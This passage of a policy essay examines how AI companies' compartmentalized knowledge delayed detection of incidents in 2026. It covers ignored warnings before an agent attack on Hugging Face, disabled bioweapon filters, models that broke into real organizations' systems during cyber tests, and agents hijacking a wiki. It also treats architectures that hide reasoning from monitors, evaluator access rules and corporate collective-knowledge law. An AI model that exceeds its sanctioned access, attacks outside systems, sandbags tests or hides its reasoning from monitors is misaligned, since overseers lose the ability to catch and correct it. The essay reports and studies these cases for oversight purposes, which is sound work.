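But once executives have been warned that the company isn't watching its models properly, they should take little reassurance from an absence of alarms. As the earlier calculation showed, a board learns nothing from three teams that would report "no concern" whatever they saw. Executives also can't later excuse themselves by saying they hadn't heard about particular incidents, because they had been told why they might not hear.

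Two employees also told the Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company dismissed them or acted on them too slowly. These accounts mix two failures that call for different remedies, because a slow response may come from an overloaded reporting system, while dismissing a concern is a decision. According to employees, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. So the emails may have reached top executives without reaching Altman.

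The Times describes a clearer case of delay involving an outsider. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, used OpenAI's official reporting programme to submit a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. The report languished until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. OpenAI already had the information and nobody there wanted to suppress it, but the report got through only because Wardle happened to know people at the company.

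By the end of September, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. This showed that staff warnings could change a decision. But the announcement came after a damaging public incident and several official inquiries, so it doesn't show how the company would have treated the same warning in the spring.

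### Anthropic's missing classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check what users and models write, to block help with biological weapons. It first released a model with them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic on the platforms where people chat with its models and rate them to help train them. Anthropic disclosed this in a Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

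The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no record of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the platforms' users, and according to the report, many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even less capable would-be weapon makers.

Probably no single person knew all of this. Engineers could have found out what the setting did, the staff who ran the feedback platforms knew that outsiders used them, and the vendors knew how little screening they did. Each fact was fairly ordinary, but together they meant that tens of thousands of loosely screened people could use a model without its main protection against biological misuse. The staff who assessed risk were in the best position to connect these facts, but Anthropic now acknowledges that its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap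 was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The case combines split knowledge with knowledge held by partners, and nothing in the published account suggests that a secrecy rule caused it. Anthropic had people responsible for judging the total risk in its February report, but the gap persisted because their list of places to look was incomplete. Even someone cleared to see everything would have missed it unless someone had asked which traffic the classifiers did not cover.

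The harm appears to have been small. Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent in those eleven months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Sonnet 5 may have failed to mark some conversations that involved misuse. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps are now more likely, and raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

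A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the delay was in the company finding out. The contractors knew what they had done but had no reason to report it.

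Anthropic also used another model, Mythos 5, to check whether its August report reflected what the company knew. It gave an instance of the model access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left anything out. After 24 minutes, Mythos 5 produced a review that called the draft largely faithful but found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. Mythos 5 also wrote that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour, and could have published a summary without the sensitive details.

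Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. The review acknowledged that a company's own model is a poor independent judge of its maker. But the model had read material from more parts of the company than most employees can access, and the finding about the removed incident concerns information that Anthropic had and outsiders still lack.

### Incidents in transcripts nobody had read

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which models had gained access to the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April. All three happened in or through test environments supplied by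 Irregular, an outside contractor.

Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines did. The company attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither side knew about the error until July. If neither knew, both had assumed the machines were offline and nobody had checked. The knowledge was therefore not split between them, as it usually is in a misunderstanding, where one party believes there is access and the other believes there isn't. More conversation between the companies would have helped only if it had prompted someone to test the connection.

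Anthropic notified the three victim organizations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. But the test transcripts had contained the evidence since April. In four runs that attacked the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in its reasoning. Anyone reading one of those transcripts would have learned of the danger three months before the company did.

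The search, which used AI agents to look through the transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first, and found no other cases as severe.

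The January incident happened in an environment built by the same contractor and involved the same kind of error. If someone had read its transcript that month, the company could have checked its other tests and perhaps prevented the later three. Nobody was keeping it secret. Anthropic found it because staff preparing evidence for an outsider had to work out which records existed, which had not been fully settled in the first, hurried search. Outside investigation can help in this way even if the investigators notice nothing themselves.

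Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly treated the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have based such strong claims on what the model wrote. The tester in the opening example closed her case on the same kind of evidence. Anthropic corrected its own mistake by testing whether the models behaved differently when given clearer signs that the internet was real. Clearer signs made little difference to Mythos 5's behavior until they became unambiguous.

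### One contractor, several clients

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI. According to the August letter from Casar and his colleagues, Irregular identified a separate incident in which OpenAI's models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. The cause was again partly a misconfiguration. OpenAI published this on 4 August, eight days after Anthropic notified Irregular of the problem in Anthropic's tests. The dates are consistent with Irregular learning of the fault from Anthropic and then checking its work for OpenAI, but they don't prove this.

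A contractor that tests models for rival companies would normally promise each client confidentiality, so it couldn't tell one company another's test scores or what an unreleased model could do. It could still warn a client to check whether the machines in its tests can reach the internet, which would disclose nothing about anyone's model. If the contractor had very few clients, the recipient might guess which of them had been affected, but sending the same warning to every client at once would reduce this problem. The fault was in the contractor's own test environment, so the warning would mostly disclose the contractor's mistake.

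For that reason commercial embarrassment may deter disclosure more than confidentiality does, as it may have for Halliburton with its cement. But there is no evidence that Irregular held anything back, and by Anthropic's account it had nothing to report before 27 July. In the months before that, the fault was inadequate checking, and Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

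Like a shared contractor, the UK government's AI Security Institute tests several companies' models, but it publishes more of what it finds. In August it disclosed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during its tests. It has also reported an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because it can speak publicly, the institute can warn all the companies at once, which may be harder for a contractor bound by separate agreements.

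Much less is public about who knew what at Meta and Google. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta disclosed its case in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Frenkel and colleagues report that models from both companies had attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. If that is right, these cases resemble Anthropic's transcripts more than OpenAI's ignored emails, but the evidence is too thin to be confident.

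### An open secret

Some knowledge about these incidents was never confined to one team or company. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, describes "an open secret among AI developers" that they had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still didn't know how to prevent one. Helen Toner directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, so she was well placed to hear this view, though she may overstate how widely people shared it.

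Expecting that some model will one day break out of a test is different from knowing that agents on a particular server have started to. OpenAI's staff could not have worked out what to do on 27 June from the expectation alone. But the expectation undermines any claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, and it makes a lack of monitoring harder to excuse, because people who expect an accident have a reason to look for signs of it.

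Public disclosures prompted companies to act on that general expectation and look for incidents. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July led OpenAI to make its first enquiry the next day. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to start a review, which found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic then urged other companies to search their own records. Developers had apparently shared the same worry for years without checking whether it had already come true. The announcements seem to have worked like the father's statement in the muddy children puzzle, though they also supplied new facts and created pressure from politicians and the press.

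Toner says the companies disclosed these events voluntarily, and none of the policies then in place for managing risks from the most advanced models would have required them to alert the public or a government. The Next Web disagrees about Europe, saying the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents.

Voluntary disclosure has already proved unreliable. On 7 September Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. The incident closely resembled the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. While that knowledge stayed inside OpenAI, other developers had one less reason to look for the same behaviour in their own models,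 and operators of similar websites had no reason to check their sites.

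## When the secret is itself safety information: model architecture and outside evaluators

OpenAI's researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face partly by reading what the agents had written to themselves while they worked. Whether investigators can do the same with later models depends on the models' architecture, one of the secrets AI companies guard most closely. A design detail that would alarm a safety researcher may also be valuable to a competitor.

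### How a design can hide reasoning

Since late 2024, leading models have worked through hard problems in a written chain of thought before answering. This text is part of the computation, because a language model normally passes information through a fixed stack of layers only once per word, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it has to write something down. If a problem takes 40 steps and one pass allows four, the model needs ten passes and has to leave nine intermediate results in the text, where a person or a monitoring program can read them. A model designed to send information through the same layers ten times before each word could finish all 40 steps and write only the answer.

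Real models don't divide their work so neatly, and even written reasoning can be misleading, as Anthropic learned from its own test transcripts. But monitoring software can't recover a reasoning step that a model never wrote down.

Nobody seems to have planned this as a safety feature. Joshua Saxe, who once led technical work on AI security at Meta, called it a "happy coincidence", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that companies should preserve it. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

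A safety researcher mainly needs to know the effect of a design, such as how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning, while a rival wants the method. But the effect is also useful to a rival, because knowing that an approach works reduces the risk of wasting effort on it. A company that tells an outsider its new model can reason much further without writing has therefore revealed part of the secret.

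### The dispute over Astra and the three dismissals

In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni, by then at OpenAI, posted a link to it in a company Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

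By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. He told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

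OpenAI was working with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI made him its main technical contact with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

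On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Information called the technique "recurrent depth", according to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores*. The name suggests a design that reuses layers, like the one in the example above, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

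Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

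OpenAI attributes the dismissals to the researchers' conduct. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the company's first statement, which said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders added that a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The leaders wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

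The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company or being The Information's source. Korbak wrote that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he did it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruitment work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but did not say publicly what was. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The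 Information.

Both sides accept that there were chats on Signal, but they disagree about whether anything protected passed through them. Disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, and Korbak calls them basic good practice, but they also destroyed the record that might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI. OpenAI has published no evidence of a leak by any of the three, though it may hold evidence that it can't release without revealing more. In statements quoted in the press, it accuses them of mishandling information, not of giving The Information its story. Wang's case has nothing to do with evaluators, which fits OpenAI's claim that the matter was wider than contact with outsiders, but it doesn't show that her conduct deserved dismissal.

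The dispute also shows how someone can reveal a secret without stating it. If a researcher with access to an unreleased model suddenly urges other companies to renounce a type of design, a listener may guess what he has seen, even if the proposal contains no technical details. This gives a company an understandable reason to suspect even an employee who has followed the rules, and it makes the rules hard to write. In 1943 the Manhattan Project at least named the people from Chicago and Los Alamos who could talk to each other and the subjects they could discuss. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, but no public account makes clear which channels and subjects it covered.

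In an open letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and honour its promise to admit outside auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, but he has a stake in the dispute and nobody has surveyed the staff. The dismissals would worry employees whatever the reason for them, because people who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all such conversations. In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

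### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators' terms have improved since METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, and METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It did not consider the work an audit, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. By 2026 it was able to publish a joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

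In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could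 disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

| Arrangement | Access | Kept back | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, escorted, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | Not stated publicly | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
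| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people with company hardware, office space and systems similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, records and approved staff | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
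| METR at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Matters outside that run | Findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | Six weeks on site; selected models, alignment tests and their results, approved staff | Most of what an employee could see | Nothing about models used only inside the company |

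Anthropic's deal with METR gives the evaluator the most freedom to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover. According to the same article, METR says its report will describe the limits of its access. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because Anthropic chose METR, while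 banks don't choose their regulators.

Anthropic plans to put its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which comes with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

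It isn't clear how far the exclusion of architecture goes. Reuters reported that architecture would be off limits to METR, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had told employees not to share it because of the high risk of leaks. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. Under a redaction rule, METR could see the design and judge whether removing it from a report misleads readers, which it couldn't do without access. Anthropic may also do both, denying access and redacting any architecture details METR comes across by accident.

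A rule barring evaluators from architecture details would also be hard to reconcile with METR's view of what evaluators need. In October, METR wrote that evaluators would ideally have access to the codebase, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The code that builds a model describes its architecture, so evaluators barred from the architecture could not see all of the code.

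OpenAI's summer pilot gave METR and Redwood deep access but weaker rights to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had done so in some earlier evaluations, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share, so readers know that something is missing but apparently not what kind of information it is. Both organizations expected more transparency next time.

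Under the November agreements, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The attestation rule protects OpenAI against rumour, and Apollo's right to report refusals gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often. But the rule works badly for the fragments of knowledge that matter most here, such as an engineer's suspicion that nobody has written down.

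The rules on conversation are even stricter. OpenAI approves which staff Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't report a danger discreetly this way. METR had proposed private staff interviews a month earlier. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

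OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement lists "source code" among the resources for assessors, depending on what each evaluation needs. That could include more of a model's design than Anthropic allows METR to see, but nobody has said publicly whether it does. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, doubts that the assessments are independent at all. The stronger criticism is that the access doesn't match Altman's own words, because an employee isn't limited to one training run, or to approved colleagues for six weeks.

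It is also unclear who at OpenAI oversees these limits. Blumenthal asked the company in September what role the board's Safety and Security Committee had played in its work with independent auditors. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the same committee.

### Judging a redaction from behind it

Readers of a risk report can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a technical detail or the main evidence against the report's conclusion. METR addresses this by reading the unredacted report and telling the public whether the redactions are fair. It did this in an October 2025 review of Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly undermine its developer. METR concluded that the stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

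METR has since made the method more systematic. In its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions on four criteria, starting with the scope of the redactions. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public can't see. In May it reviewed another Anthropic report and published two versions of its review. METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it. Publishing both lets readers see how METR's judgment changed. Two more reviews, covering parts of Anthropic's August report, followed on 20 October and 5 November.

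This is a tear-line summary of the redaction, which tells the public whether the missing material would change the argument without revealing it. It is better than a company's assurance because METR's reputation suffers if it vouches for a misleading report. But Anthropic supplied all the evidence for the 2025 review, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can judge a redaction only after seeing the redacted material. If Anthropic tells METR nothing about architecture, there will be no architectural details to redact from METR's reports and no redactions for METR to dispute, even though this may be the most important gap.

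A company can shape a report by controlling its wording, even without redactions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack before publication and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. That is reassuring, but changes of emphasis are harder than deletions for outsiders to detect or reviewers to mark.

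METR also compartmentalizes its own work. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, according to METR (2026). For each evaluation, METR creates a copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Companies have good reason to want this, but two METR researchers studying different companies' models might each notice signs of the same opaque design and be unable to compare notes. METR's joint report on four companies shows that someone at METR can combine such evidence, at least with the companies' consent.

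### The case for keeping the design inside

The companies' case for withholding architecture rests on four premises:

1. Someone who has seen a design can carry it to a rival in memory.
2. Each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.
3. A leak speeds up rivals, which also leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe.
4. People inside the company can judge the risk a design creates.

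It follows that showing the design to outsiders would add danger and little knowledge.

The first premise is sound, and the experts in RAND's workshop made a similar point. The second is true but leaves open how much the risk grows. Evaluators who work with several companies are a particular worry. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from embedding at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Employees, who far outnumber evaluators, also change companies. METR has had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

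The third premise is stronger than critics usually allow, as the Astra affair shows. If The Information's account was right, every other company learned from the leak that a less readable design could be more powerful. Pachocki's fear of a race into such designs is a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. The same fear also supports the agreement Balesni wanted, since secrecy delays a race only until somebody else finds the technique.

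The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. OpenAI itself wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots". Balesni and Korbak, who were insiders, judged that companies should give up such designs. Insiders may be able to judge the risk, but that helps only if the company acts on their conclusions, and need-to-know rules also keep many insiders from seeing the design.

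### The case against developing AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that developing advanced AI in secret is unsafe. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable system has the aims its makers intend, he reasoned, so any one group is likely to overlook something. Secrecy reduces the number of people who can check the work, and the few who remain are paid by the firm. Mistakes are therefore more likely to survive in a secret project than in one that outsiders can examine.

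Adding reviewers helps if they notice different things. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of spotting a flaw, five reviewers will find it 41% of the time and fifty will find it more than 99% of the time. Colleagues who share training, data and assumptions are not independent, so adding forty-five more of them would help less than this, and adding a few outsiders might help more than their number suggests. In experiments on hidden profiles, however, large groups often fail to discuss what only one member knows. Reviewers who report separately avoid some of that problem.

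His point about pay also needs a qualification. The researchers who opposed opaque designs at OpenAI spoke up even though the company employed them. They also lost their jobs, and other employees can't be sure that their advocacy wasn't the reason. But outside evaluators depend on the companies too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that causes trouble. Goodfire, the fourth organization in OpenAI's November programme, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation.

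The companies and their critics disagree less than it seems. Kokotajlo's argument shows why more people should examine a design, but they can do so without the company publishing it. The companies' first three premises are reasons not to publish a design, but much weaker reasons not to show it to a handful of cleared outsiders. The two sides still disagree about whether insiders' judgment is good enough alone, and on the evidence of 2026 it isn't. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed that if ten insiders have access to a model, one person at METR must have it too. The same rule could apply to architectures. The tenth insider already adds a risk of leaks, which the company accepted for the sake of the product.

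### Certifying a property without showing the design

If companies still refuse, an evaluator might be able to establish that a model is safe in some respect without learning how it works. This is fairly easy for some properties. For example, a tester can give a model problems that need a known number of steps, let it write only the answer, and record the longest one it can solve. A sharp rise from one model to the next would show that the newer model can do much more reasoning without writing it down, whatever design is responsible. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is also about behaviour: that the reasoning behind any attempt to undermine the company would be detectable. But such tests set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because it may fail if the tester prompted it badly or if it is deliberately underperforming.

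Cryptography and special hardware can hide more. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a company that wants to protect its model and an evaluator that wants to protect its tests, which lose their value if the company can train on them. One possible arrangement uses a computer that neither side can look inside. The company loads the model and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the score comes out. Anyone who later receives the fingerprint of the model in use can compare it with the published one to check that this is the model that passed.

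The sealed computer could also run a program that inspects the design and reports only yes or no, for example on whether the model ever sends information back through its layers before writing a word. That answer may itself be the secret, as in the earlier example of the two switches. A "no" would reveal little about a conventional model, but a rival would learn from a "yes" what to try. If all companies but one published a "no", readers would suspect that the last company's answer was "yes". A company could avoid this by giving the answer only to a regulator or a cleared evaluator, but then it would again be trusting an outsider with part of the design.

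A certificate is also useful only if it certifies the right property. The officers at Oak Ridge judged the plant's safety by the amount of uranium a bomb needs, which was the wrong test for uranium in water. An evaluator who checks only for reused layers will miss a design that hides reasoning in some other way.

So an evaluator can certify a specific behaviour, and perhaps a specific feature of the design, without seeing the whole design. But nobody can certify without seeing it that nothing in the design undermines the other evidence of safety, because the evaluator would first have to think of every way it might. The tester in the opening example could not have checked for a fault in a training method she had never heard of.

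## When an organization counts as knowing what its members know

Suppose a law requires AI companies to notify a regulator within 15 days if a model that failed a weapons test has been used by outsiders while its filters were off. Knowingly breaking this rule is a crime. At one company, a tester knows that a model failed the test, an engineer knows that its filters were off for most of March, and an account manager knows that a customer used it that month. The three work in separate compartments, and the 15 days pass without a report. Did the company know it had to report?

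The three employees have distributed knowledge of the duty to report, because what they know, taken together, implies it. A court still has to decide whether that is enough to punish the company. American courts have given different answers under different laws, and a British rule for banks would excuse some firms whose staff collectively knew all the facts.

### Adding up what employees know

Some American courts treat a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. In the 1980s, banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government within 15 days. According to the ruling, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 on 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984. Each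 time he handed one teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash as a lump sum. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it willfully, so the jury had to decide what the bank knew about its duty. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew anything a single employee had learned in the course of their work, and also the total of what all its employees had learned. If Employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, she said, "the bank knows them all".

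The bank objected that the jury could then convict it merely for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that companies divide work and knowledge into small components and that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee knew enough to understand what was going on. It called the jury instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank with "the compartmentalized structure common to all large corporations". The judges were thinking of ordinary departments, but their reasoning applies at least as well to secrecy rules that a company imposes on purpose.

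Under the instruction, the jury could add up what employees knew, but it needed more than that to call the bank's failure willful. It also had to find either that some employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. To judge indifference, jurors could consider whether the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and carried out its own policies.

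The prosecutors hardly needed the doctrine, because the bank's head tellers knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the reporting rules. A former teller testified that one head teller had once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff thought he might be a bookmaker. But the jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers and convicted only the bank.

Under this approach, the AI company in the example knew that it had to report. To convict it, a jury would also need evidence of indifference, for example that the company had never assigned anyone to check whether a report was due.

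### Why innocent fragments don't make a fraud

In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to combine what different employees knew in a fraud case. The company, known as SAIC, was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on standards for releasing recycled radioactive materials. It had promised to have no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in recycling such materials from government buildings at Oak Ridge. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the government. The jury awarded $78 for breach of contract. It also found that SAIC had submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements, for which the trial court ordered the company to pay about $6.5 million.

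The trial judge had told the jurors to treat what SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because of this instruction and ordered a new trial. Quoting an earlier ruling, it wrote that such a pool would let a plaintiff prove fraud by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" held by people who had never been in contact. Under the instruction, the jury could have found SAIC liable for fraud even if nobody there knew about both sets of contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

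The court's objection makes sense because fraud requires someone to be dishonest, or at least reckless about the truth. Suppose a clerk sends the government a bill without knowing about a conflict, and a consultant knows about the conflict but has nothing to do with the bill. Together they know enough to tell that the bill is false, but neither of them has deceived anyone.

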